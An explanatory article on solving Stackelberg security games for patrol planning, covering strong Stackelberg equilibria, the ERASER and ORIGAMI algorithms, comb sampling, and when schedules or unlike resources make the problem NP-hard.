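# Computing Equilibria in Large Security Games: Solving Time and the Cost of Approximation

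## What a security game asks a solver to compute

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender has a few resources, such as patrols or dog teams, and more targets than those resources can protect at once. An attacker studies how the defender behaves and then strikes one target. Security games are a type of Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm moves first and a rival responds. Solving a security game means finding the best way to spread the resources, assuming the attacker will respond to it as well as possible.

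Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a program built on this model, since August 2007 to place road checkpoints and dog patrols around eight terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, began limited use of a related program, IRIS, in October 2009. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes both programs. The air marshals' problem is thousands of times larger, since they help protect about 29,000 flights a day, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2009). A method that can solve the airport problem may never finish on one that size.

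### Five targets and two resources

Suppose an airport has five terminals and two dog teams, and each team can guard any one terminal. Each terminal has four payoffs: what the defender and the attacker each receive if the attacker strikes while a team is there, and what each receives if no team is there.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
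|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | −7 | −1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | −6 | 0 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, but as in every security game, covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if the attacker strikes there. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a resource covers it. If the attacker strikes terminal 1 while it is uncovered, the defender loses 10 whether the dogs are at terminals 2 and 3 or at 4 and 5.

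A pure strategy is one complete assignment of teams to terminals. With two teams and five terminals, there are ten. A mixed strategy gives each assignment a probability, and every morning the defender draws one at random according to those probabilities. Here is one mixed strategy.

| Terminals guarded | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.1 |
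| 2 and 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 |

A target's coverage is the probability that some resource protects it, found by adding the probabilities of the rows in which the target appears. Terminal 1 appears in the first four rows, so its coverage is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.5 each for terminals 2 and 3, and 0.2 each for terminals 4 and 5. The five coverages add up to 2 because every assignment protects exactly two terminals.

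Different mixtures can produce the same coverage. Move the 0.1 on "2 and 4" to "2 and 5", and the 0.1 on "3 and 5" to "3 and 4", and all five coverages stay where they were. Neither player would notice the change in payoff, since the expected payoff from a strike on target *t* depends on the mixture only through the coverage cₜ:

expected payoff = cₜ × (payoff if covered) + (1 − cₜ) × (payoff if uncovered)

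The same formula applies to both players, each with their own two payoffs. It lets an algorithm work with five coverages instead of ten probabilities, and the saving is far greater in larger games.

### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Defenders randomise because an attacker who has watched a fixed routine will strike wherever it leaves a gap. An attacker can learn the defender's odds through surveillance, but not the result of the next draw, so researchers usually model the defender as committing to those odds before the attacker chooses a target.

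The example shows what randomising is worth. If the defender always guards the same two terminals, the attacker picks the most attractive of the other three, and the least bad fixed assignment costs the defender 7. Drawing all ten assignments with equal probability gives every terminal a coverage of 0.4. The attacker then prefers terminal 1, for an expected 6, and the defender expects −5.6. The weighted mixture in the table does better:

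| Target | Coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | −3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4 | −4.6 |

The attacker now expects a payoff of 4 at every terminal and is indifferent among them. The defender would much rather the attacker strike terminal 4 than terminal 5, so the strategy's value to the defender depends on how the attacker breaks the tie.

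A solver's standard task is to compute a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) defines an SSE as a pair, a defender's mixed strategy and a target, that meets three conditions. First, the target is a best response for the attacker, meaning that no other target gives the attacker a higher payoff against that strategy. Second, among the attacker's best responses, the target gives the defender the highest payoff. Third, no other mixed strategy would give the defender a higher payoff if the attacker chose a target by the same two rules.

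The SSE of the example is the weighted mixture together with a strike on terminal 4, and it gives the defender −2.2. To do better, the defender would need more than 0.2 coverage on terminal 4 with the attacker still choosing to strike there. The attacker would then expect less than 4 at terminal 4, so every other terminal would also have to offer less than 4, and each would need more coverage than it has. Two dog teams cannot provide that much coverage. Inducing the attacker to strike any other terminal runs into the same limit and gives the defender a worse payoff.

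A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The usual justification for this implausible-sounding assumption is that the defender can induce the same choice with a small shift in coverage. If the defender takes 0.04 of coverage from terminal 4 and adds 0.01 to each of the others, the attacker expects 4.4 at terminal 4 and less than 4 anywhere else, and the defender expects −2.36. With smaller shifts, the defender can get as close to −2.2 as they like. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the way that hurts the defender most, and none exists in this game. Every small shift can be improved by a smaller one, but with no shift at all the attacker chooses terminal 5 and the defender's payoff drops to −4.6. A strong equilibrium exists in every Stackelberg game, which is a large part of its appeal.

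A small change in coverage does not always get the attacker to break a tie in the defender's favor. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, point out that ties are normal in these games, since an efficient defender wastes no coverage on making any target less attractive than it needs to be. They give an example in which the single resource must follow one of four schedules, where a schedule is a set of targets that one resource covers together, like the flights of a round trip. The defender's SSE value is −1/3, but the schedules tie the coverages to one another, so any small adjustment sends the attacker to the wrong target and the defender can secure only about −2/3 this way. A different strategy, which the SSE calculation passes over, secures almost −1/2. In games with schedules, a computed SSE value can therefore overstate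 the protection the defender gets. This problem does not arise in the five-terminal game, where each team guards one terminal and any pair is allowed.

### Zero-sum and general-sum games

In a zero-sum game the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. If the defender's payoffs in the example were the negatives of the attacker's, the defender would lose 4 under the weighted mixture whichever terminal was attacked, so the tie would not matter. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, recall that the main solution concepts all give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games. One of these concepts is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

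The example as it stands is a general-sum game because terminal 5 is worth less to the attacker than terminal 4, yet an unopposed strike on terminal 5 hurts the defender twice as much. The deployed games are also general-sum. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker caught by police at the Los Angeles airport may still value the publicity. A terrorist group also weighs the cost of mounting an attack, which the defender may not care about.

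In general-sum games, a player can benefit simply from committing to a strategy. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues illustrate this in *IRIS* with a small game in which a row player chooses A or B and a column player chooses C or D.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. If the two players move at the same time, the row player plays A, because A pays more than B whatever the column player does. The column player's best response to A is C, so the row player gets 2. If instead the row player commits to choosing between A and B by a coin toss, and the column player knows this, the column player does better with D, which has an expected payoff of 1, than with C, which has 0.5. The row player then averages 3.5.

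All this assumes that the attacker learns the odds. Korzhyk and colleagues considered attackers who strike without costly surveillance or cannot see undercover officers. They proved that if a resource may always cover only some of the targets on its schedule, every SSE strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy in the simultaneous-move game. The dog teams meet this condition, so the defender loses nothing by planning for an observant attacker. The result can fail for air marshals, who must fly complete tours, but exceptions were very rare in the experiments.

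The basic model also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues call at best an approximation. One remedy is to allow several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and probability. The airport police might, for instance, assign a 20 percent probability to a well-financed group and 80 percent to an amateur. The defender must then choose one mixed strategy to use against all the types.

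### Polynomial, exponential and NP-hard

A list of ten pure strategies fits on half a page, but with 100 targets and 10 resources the list would have about 17 trillion rows, so it matters how the computation needed to solve a game grows with its size.

Computer scientists measure a problem's size by the length of its description. Describing the five-terminal game takes twenty payoffs and the number of teams. In a restricted test of IRIS on real data, a week's schedule had 2,571 valid flights and therefore 10,284 payoffs, which fit in a small file. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by some fixed power of the description's length. It takes exponential time if each added unit of length multiplies the work by a constant factor. The table compares *n* cubed with 2 to the *n*, and its last column assumes a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

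| *n* | *n*³ | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a microsecond |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 1.1 billion | a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

At *n* = 10 the cubic and exponential methods take nearly the same time, so a small test is a poor guide to how a method will perform at larger *n*. At *n* = 100 the cubic method still finishes in a thousandth of a second. Doubling the machine's speed lets the exponential method handle only one more unit of *n* in the same time.

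Some versions of the security game are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Lance Fortnow's example of a problem in NP, from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is trivial because it means looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026.

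A proof that a problem is NP-hard does not prove that it needs exponential time. 3-SAT, for decades the textbook example of a hard problem, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. 3-SAT remains NP-hard, and the best known algorithm for it still takes longer than polynomial time.

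None of this makes patrol schedules faster to compute. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow notes that the new algorithm offers nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even for 3-SAT, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

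NP-hardness describes the worst case. Fortnow allows that P and NP may differ while practical solvers still work well on the instances people care about. A version of the security game can be NP-hard even if a solver needs only a second for a particular airport's instance.

### Two questions about any method

A method can be judged by how its solving time grows with the size of the game and by how well its answer defends. Choosing among the assignments with equal probability takes no computation for an airport of any size, but in the example with ten assignments it gives the defender −5.6, while the optimum is −2.2. The difference of 3.4 is the method's quality loss. A method that lists every assignment and finds the exact SSE has a quality loss of zero, but it is impractical with 100 terminals and 10 teams because there are too many assignments to list.

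Running time is simple to report, though it depends on the machine and the test games. Quality loss is harder to interpret and measure. It is measured on the scale the security experts used to assign payoffs, so a loss of 3.4 is large in a game where the worst outcome is −10 and negligible in one where it is −10,000. Measuring it also requires the optimum, which researchers may not have computed for the games where approximation is most tempting. In that case, they compare the strategy with an upper bound on the optimum, and the gap they report may be larger than the true loss.

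## The basic game, which polynomial algorithms solve exactly

The simplest version of the game has identical resources that can each cover any one target, and a single attacker whose payoffs the defender knows. The five-terminal airport fits this description. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) of such a game, and in 2009 one of them solved a game with a million targets.

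### One linear program per target

The defender's problem looks awkward because, as the defender shifts coverage from one target to another, the attacker's choice stays the same up to a point and then switches, making the defender's payoff jump.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a way around this in 2006, and it works for any two-player game in which one player commits and the other responds. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, describes it as divide and conquer. For each target, the method considers only the mixed strategies that make attacking that target a best response. Within that group, the defender's payoff has no jumps. It is a weighted sum with the probabilities as weights, and the condition that the attacker does at least as well at this target as at any other is a set of linear inequalities. Finding the best strategy in the group is therefore a linear program (LP),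 which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. The method solves one LP for each target and keeps the strategy with the highest value.

In the small game, the row player commits to a mixture of A and B, and the column player responds with C or D. Solving it takes two linear programs. Let *p* be the probability of A. The column player then expects *p* from C and 2(1 − *p*) from D.

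- The LP for C considers only mixtures with *p* of at least 2/3, where C is a best response. The row player gets 1 + *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1, for a payoff of 2.
- The LP for D considers only mixtures with *p* of at most 2/3. The row player gets 3 + *p*, which is highest at *p* = 2/3, for a payoff of about 3.67.

The row player's optimal strategy is to play A two-thirds of the time, which earns more than the 3.5 from a coin toss. At exactly 2/3, the column player is indifferent between C and D. The LP for D allows this tie and resolves it in the row player's favour, as the definition of an SSE requires.

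Some of the LPs may have no solution, because no commitment makes the corresponding response a best response. At least one LP always has a solution, since every mixed strategy has some best response. Conitzer and Korzhyk show in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* that the LPs can be merged into one.

This takes time polynomial in the size of the game's payoff table, but in a security game that table has a row for every assignment of resources to targets. With 100 targets and 10 resources, the method requires solving 100 LPs with 17 trillion variables each.

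### Coverage in place of assignments

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, avoided listing every possible assignment of resources to targets. Since the defender's strategy affects payoffs only through coverage, they represented it as *n* coverages, one per target, and both players' payoffs as 4*n* numbers. A game with 100 targets and 10 resources then needs only 100 coverages and 400 payoffs.

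In this compact form, the LP for a given target maximises the defender's expected payoff at that target, subject to three conditions:

- every coverage lies between 0 and 1;
- the coverages add up to no more than the number of resources, *m*;
- the attacker expects at least as much at the given target as at any other.

There are *n* of these LPs, each with *n* variables, so the total work is polynomial in the number of targets. The five-terminal game needs five LPs, whose best values for the defender are −3.4, −3.0, −4.0, −2.2 and −4.6 for terminals 1 to 5. The highest of these, −2.2 from the fourth LP, is the SSE value. All five LPs give the same coverage, under which the attacker expects a payoff of 4 at every terminal, and they differ only in which terminal the attacker strikes.

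A zero-sum game can be solved with only one LP. The attacker always strikes the target where the defender's expected payoff is lowest, so the LP maximises a number *u* that is at most the defender's expected payoff at every target.

Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that a real mixture of assignments can produce every coverage the compact form allows, without which the form would be useless. The allowed coverages form a many-sided solid, so each is a weighted average of the solid's corners. At a corner, at least *n* − 1 of the coverages are 0 or 1. If the total is exactly *m*, the remaining coverage must also be 0 or 1, because *m* is a whole number. If the total is below *m*, all *n* coverages are 0 or 1. Each corner is therefore an actual assignment, perhaps with some resources idle, and a weighted average of corners is a mixture of assignments. The proof requires that each resource be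 free to cover any single target.

### ERASER: all the cases in one program

Kiekintveld and colleagues did not solve the LPs one at a time. Their algorithm ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources) combines them in a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each target *t* has a coverage cₜ and a switch aₜ, which is either 0 or 1. Exactly one switch is 1, and it marks the target the attacker strikes. Two further variables, *d* and *k*, stand for the defender's and the attacker's payoffs. The program maximises *d* under the same limits on coverage as before and two more constraints for every target:

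- *d* − (defender's expected payoff at *t*) ≤ (1 − aₜ) × Z
- 0 ≤ *k* − (attacker's expected payoff at *t*) ≤ (1 − aₜ) × Z

Z is a constant much larger than any payoff. At the target whose switch is 1, the right-hand sides are zero, so *d* cannot exceed the defender's payoff there and *k* must equal the attacker's. At every other target, Z is so large that the upper limits have no effect, but the zero on the left still applies, so *k* must be at least the attacker's payoff there. The switch must therefore be 1 at a target where the attacker's payoff is highest.

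Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard in general, and solvers usually split the problem into cases and discard those that cannot contain the best answer. But ERASER's binary variables have only *n* possible settings, and each setting leaves the LP for one target. Solving those *n* LPs therefore solves the game, so the binary variables in Kiekintveld and colleagues' formulation do not make the game itself hard.

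### ORIGAMI: no program to solve

ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), from the same paper, needs neither an LP nor whole-number variables. Unlike ERASER, it requires that at every target the defender strictly prefers a covered attack to an uncovered one, and the attacker strictly prefers the reverse. Most security problems meet this condition. An exception would be an attacker who valued publicity so much that being caught made no difference, so coverage would not deter them.

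The algorithm builds up the attack set, the targets that tie for the attacker's highest expected payoff. It starts with the target that is most attractive when uncovered and adds coverage until the next most attractive target ties with it. It then adds coverage to both, keeping them tied, until a third target ties with them, and so on until the resources run out.

Suppose the defender has one resource and four targets. The attacker gets 10, 8, 5 and 2 from striking them when they are uncovered, and nothing from striking a covered one. To lower the attacker's expected payoff at a target from *u* to *x*, the defender must cover that target with probability 1 − *x*/*u*.

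| Attacker's best payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 4.71 | 0.529 | 0.412 | 0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.15 |

Target 2 joins the attack set when the attacker's payoff at target 1 has fallen to 8, and target 3 joins when it has fallen to 5. Adding target 4 would take 2.15 resources, but the defender has only one. ORIGAMI therefore divides the 0.125 left after the third row among the first three targets in proportion to 1/10, 1/8 and 1/5. This keeps them tied, because a target with a smaller payoff needs more coverage for the same reduction. The final coverages are 9/17, 7/17, 1/17 and 0, and the attacker expects 80/17, or about 4.71, at each of the first three targets.

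The defender's payoffs matter only at this point. Suppose the defender loses nothing from a covered strike, and 6, 9, 4 and 20 from an uncovered strike at the four targets. The expected losses at the three tied targets are about 2.8, 5.3 and 3.8. The attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so in the SSE the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender's expected loss is about 2.8. Different values for the uncovered losses could change which target the attacker strikes, but not the coverage.

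As in the five-terminal game, no other coverage does better, because adding coverage to the struck target would mean adding it to the other tied targets too, and the resource is already used up. Target 4 stays uncovered, even though a strike there would be the worst for the defender, because the attacker expects 2 from it and 4.71 elsewhere. Leaving it uncovered is right only if the defender's estimate of the attacker's payoffs is correct.

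ORIGAMI can also stop before it has used all the resources. If the defender has two resources and the attacker gets 6 from striking target 1 even when it is covered, spending a full resource on target 1 lowers the attacker's payoff there only to 6. Target 2 needs 0.25 coverage to match that payoff, and the remaining 0.75 of a resource cannot reduce what the attacker gets.

The whole procedure takes a number of steps proportional to *n*², because each of up to *n* rounds updates up to *n* coverages. Shi, Tang and colleagues, in *Designing the Game to Play*, brought this down to *n* log *n* by searching for the size of the attack set directly. Let *u* be the attacker's uncovered payoff at a target, *v* the covered payoff, and *w* = 1/(*u* − *v*), the coverage it takes to lower the attacker's expected payoff there by 1. If the attack set uses up all *m* resources, the attacker's payoff is

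*x* = (sum of *u* × *w* over the attack set − *m*) / (sum of *w* over the attack set)

In the example, an attack set of the first two targets gives *x* = 1/0.225, or about 4.44. This is less than the 5 available at target 3, so the set must be larger. All four targets give about 3.24, which is more than the attacker could get at target 4 even if it were uncovered, so the set must be smaller. Three targets give 2/0.425, or 4.71, which ends the search. Each trial rules out about half of the remaining sizes, so a million targets need about 20 trials. The formula also recovers the attacker's payoff in the five-terminal game, (4.5 − 2)/0.625 = 4.

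### Turning coverage into a daily assignment

To send out dog teams, the defender must turn the coverages into a mixture of specific assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues showed that a suitable mixture exists, but in practice they found it by solving an LP with one variable per assignment, which again requires the long list of assignments. Korzhyk points out that they had not shown how to build the mixture in polynomial time.

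One simple solution is comb sampling, which *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) credits to *Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010), a study of how to protect buildings in a city road network. The defender lays the targets end to end on a line, giving each a length equal to its coverage. In the five-terminal game the line has length 2, and terminals 1 to 5 occupy the intervals 0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 1.1, 1.1 to 1.6, 1.6 to 1.8 and 1.8 to 2. Each morning, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1 and guards the terminal at that point and the terminal exactly 1 further along. With more resources, the points continue at intervals of 1, like the teeth of a comb.

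| Random number | Terminals guarded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 and 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 and 5 | 0.2 |

Adding up the rows recovers the coverages of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. No terminal can receive both teams, because none is longer than 1 and the two points are 1 apart. The method takes one pass through the targets and produces a mixture of at most *n* + 1 assignments. When assignments must obey further constraints, as they do for air marshals, a sample can violate them and must then be repaired.

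Korzhyk's solution also handles resources that differ, such as dog teams that can work only in certain terminals. His LPs have a variable for each pairing of a resource with a target it can cover. Suppose the solution sends team A to terminal 1 with probability 0.6 and to terminal 2 with probability 0.4, and team B to terminals 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each. If the teams' terminals were drawn independently, both teams would be at terminal 2 a fifth of the time. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, a joint draw can avoid this. Any table of probabilities in which no row or column adds up to more than 1 is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones with at most a single 1 in any row or column. Here each row is a team and each column a terminal, so each table of zeros and ones is an assignment that sends no two teams to the same terminal.

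| Team A | Team B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 | 0.5 |
| Terminal 1 | Terminal 3 | 0.1 |
| Terminal 2 | Terminal 3 | 0.4 |

An algorithm can find such a mixture in O((*m* + *n*)^4.5) time, for *m* resources and *n* targets. Korzhyk combines this with the LPs to prove that the whole game can be solved in polynomial time, even when the resources differ.

All mixtures with the right coverage are equally good if the attacker sees nothing of the day's actual assignment. If the attacker sees part of it, comb sampling is vulnerable. In the table of random numbers above, for example, an attacker who spots a team at terminal 1 knows that terminals 4 and 5 are unguarded. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives a zero-sum example with four targets and two resources in which the defender's payoff is 0 if nothing leaks. If the attacker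 can see whether target 1 is protected, the defender gets −4/3 by always guarding either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and −8/9 by spreading the same coverage over all six pairs. The best strategy gets −1/3 and uses different coverage.

The basic game also becomes harder to solve if the attacker learns whether a target is protected. The defender's payoff then depends on how likely each pair of targets is to be protected at the same time, and Xu and colleagues proved that a key step in computing the best strategy is NP-hard even when only one target's status leaks. Their fastest remedy shuffles the order of the targets before every comb sample, which keeps each target's coverage the same and spreads the mixed strategy over exponentially many assignments. In simulated games with 20 targets and 10 resources, shuffling ran within seconds, while an optimal algorithm took about three minutes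 per game.

### The 2009 experiments

Kiekintveld and colleagues compared their algorithms with DOBSS, the mixed-integer solver behind the Los Angeles airport program, which needs the full list of assignments. They used a machine with two 3.2 GHz processors and 2 GB of memory, so the times are dated, but the differences between the methods are far larger than any difference between computers. Except where noted, each figure is an average over 20 games with random payoffs.

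With 5 resources and 20 targets, there are 15,504 assignments. DOBSS took an average of 4.68 minutes and ERASER 0.002 seconds. DOBSS's running time and memory use both grew exponentially with the number of targets. It reached its memory limit first and could not complete games that needed more than about 1 GB. ERASER's running time hardly changed over the same range.

Kiekintveld and colleagues left DOBSS out of their tests on larger games. With 25 resources and 3,000 targets, where the defender has more than 10⁶⁰ possible assignments, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI finished in seconds. Both work with the same 3,000 coverages, so the compact form cannot explain this gap. ERASER also has whole-number variables, which it passes to a general-purpose solver, while ORIGAMI has no such variables. In a single trial with 10,000 resources and a million targets, ORIGAMI took 1.51 hours. The *n*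 log *n* version would need only a sort and about 20 passes through the list, which should take a current laptop a few seconds.

The random payoffs were whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 for good outcomes and from −100 to 0 for bad ones, and real security problems may look quite different. Kiekintveld and colleagues also ran one game with data from the Los Angeles dog patrols and two air-marshal games that used a week of real public flight data and invented payoffs. For the air-marshal games, they used ERASER-C, an extension of ERASER in which a resource covers a schedule of several flights. The times are averages over 20 runs of the same game.

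| Game | Defender's pure strategies | DOBSS | ERASER or ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles dog patrols | 784 | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | ran out of memory after 435.6 seconds | 1.57 seconds |

At the airport, the compact form saved less than a second, and DOBSS was already good enough for daily use. For the larger air-marshal game, only the compact form produced an answer. But each schedule in these games covers two flights, so the proof that every allowed coverage corresponds to a real mixture of assignments no longer applies automatically. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that with arbitrary schedules, ERASER-C can return coverages that no mixture of assignments produces.

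## Where exponential growth comes from

A defender with 10 interchangeable resources and 100 targets can choose among 17,310,309,456,440 assignments. ORIGAMI still solves the game easily, without enumerating them. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) cites a 2011 algorithm whose number of steps grows in proportion to the number of targets, provided the attacker gets a payoff of zero for attacking a covered target.

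People call security games exponential for three reasons. The defender may have exponentially many assignments. A particular method may take exponential time in the worst case, as DOBSS does because it lists the assignments. Or the problem itself may be hard, so that every method is slow on some games. Hardness is usually proved by a reduction, which turns any instance of a known hard problem into a security game, so that a fast solver for security games would also solve the hard problem quickly.

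Even the number of assignments does not always grow exponentially. With the number of resources fixed at 10, going from 100 targets to 200 multiplies it by about 1,300. This growth is polynomial, but far too steep to be useful. If resources increase in proportion to targets, the growth is exponential, and going from 100 targets and 10 resources to 200 targets and 20 resources multiplies the number of assignments by about 93 trillion.

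### Schedules and unlike resources

In 2010, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Ronald Parr worked out when schedules make the game hard. It depends on how many targets a schedule contains and whether every resource can take every schedule. Korzhyk gives the proofs in his thesis.

| | One target per schedule | Pairs, out and back | Any pairs | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable resources | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
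| Unlike resources | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Out and back" means that the targets fall into two groups and every pair contains one target from each group, as when a marshal leaves on one flight and returns on another. The NP-hardness results hold even for zero-sum games.

When resources cover pairs of targets instead of single targets, the compact linear program (LP) can accept coverage that no assignment achieves. Suppose six targets form two groups of three, a resource can cover any two targets in the same group, and the defender has three resources. Using each of the six possible pairs half the time takes three resources on average, and each target belongs to two pairs, so every target's coverage adds up to 1. But at least one target is always exposed, because each group needs two resources to be fully covered and the defender has only three. The LP still allows full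 coverage because it constrains only the averages.

For interchangeable resources, Korzhyk avoids the problem by returning to the LP with one variable per assignment and solving its dual. The dual of an LP is a second LP with the same optimal value, in which variables and constraints swap places. This dual has only *n* + 1 variables for *n* targets, but one constraint for every assignment. The algorithm starts with a few constraints, solves the LP, adds a constraint that the solution violates, and repeats. Finding the worst violation means choosing the pairs that cover the greatest total weight of targets, using weights from the current solution. This is a variant of the matching problem and can be solved in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method, a general technique for linear programs, can therefore solve the whole game in polynomial time.

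When schedules contain three targets, finding a violated constraint becomes hard, and so does solving the game. Korzhyk's proof starts from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some *k* triples from a given list contain all of 3*k* items. It turns each item into a target and each triple into a schedule, and gives the defender *k* resources. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes a covered target and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's payoffs are the reverse. The defender can secure a payoff of 1 only if every assignment in the mixture protects every target, and any such assignment is an exact cover. Computing the defender's optimal payoff is therefore at least as hard as solving exact cover, which is NP-hard.

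Resources that differ in which tours they can cover are a problem even when every tour is one flight out and one flight back. Suppose there are two outbound flights, A and B, and two return flights, C and D. One marshal can fly A and C or B and D, and the other can fly A and D or B and C. If each marshal chooses between their two tours by coin toss, their probabilities of covering any given flight add up to 1. But whichever tours they choose, they share one flight and leave another unprotected.

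Korzhyk's reduction builds on this conflict. For each variable in a logical formula, he makes a ring of targets in which neighbours form pairs. One team of resources can cover the ring by taking every other pair, and a second team can cover it by taking the pairs in between. The defender has exactly half as many resources as targets, so it can protect every target only if no two resources overlap. One whole team must therefore cover the ring, which leaves members of the other team free to protect targets that stand for the formula's clauses. The free team represents the variable's value, true or false. The defender can protect everything only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula.

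Hardness results like these apply to the general problem, which allows any list of schedules. It can be easy when the schedules have a particular structure. Clanin and Bhattacharya cite work by Joshua Letchford and Conitzer that gives polynomial-time algorithms for some patrols along lines and trees.

### The defender's best response

Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, traced these results to a common cause, the defender's best-response problem. Each assignment protects a set of targets, and the rules about schedules and resources determine which sets are possible. Given weights on the targets, the problem is to find the possible set with the greatest total weight.

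A defender who knew the probability of a strike on each terminal would face this problem. Suppose the attacker in the five-terminal game strikes terminal 1 with probability 0.3, terminal 2 with probability 0.1 and each of the others with probability 0.2. A terminal's weight is the probability of a strike times what the defender gains by covering it. The gains for terminals 1 to 5 are 11, 8, 10, 4 and 7, so the weights are 3.3, 0.8, 2, 0.8 and 1.4. The dog teams should guard terminals 1 and 3, which have the largest weights.

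Xu's theorem covers all security games that share one collection of possible sets, whatever their payoffs. A polynomial algorithm can compute the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) of these games if and only if a polynomial algorithm can solve the best-response problem for the collection. The same holds for solving the zero-sum games and for finding the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender. Up to polynomial factors, then, computing any of these equilibria is as hard as finding the defender's best response.

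Xu uses the dual LP to get from best responses to equilibria, as Korzhyk did for pairs. In the zero-sum case, the dual has a variable *r* that must be at least the weight of every possible set. There may be exponentially many such constraints, but one call to a best-response algorithm checks them all, because if the heaviest set weighs no more than *r*, neither does any other. The defender needs to mix at most *n* + 1 assignments in this case. For general payoffs, the same check works on each of the *n* LPs, one for each target the attacker might strike.

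The other direction is more surprising, because computing an equilibrium looks like a narrower task than finding the best response to any attacker. Xu's proof uses a game solver to test whether some mixture of assignments achieves a given list of coverages. If a target's listed coverage is *x*, the defender gets 1/*x* when a strike there is covered and 0 when it is not. (If the listed coverage is zero, the payoffs are 2 and 1.) The listed coverages give the defender an expected payoff of 1 at every target, so the value of the zero-sum game is at least 1 if and only if some mixture of assignments gives every target at least its listed coverage.

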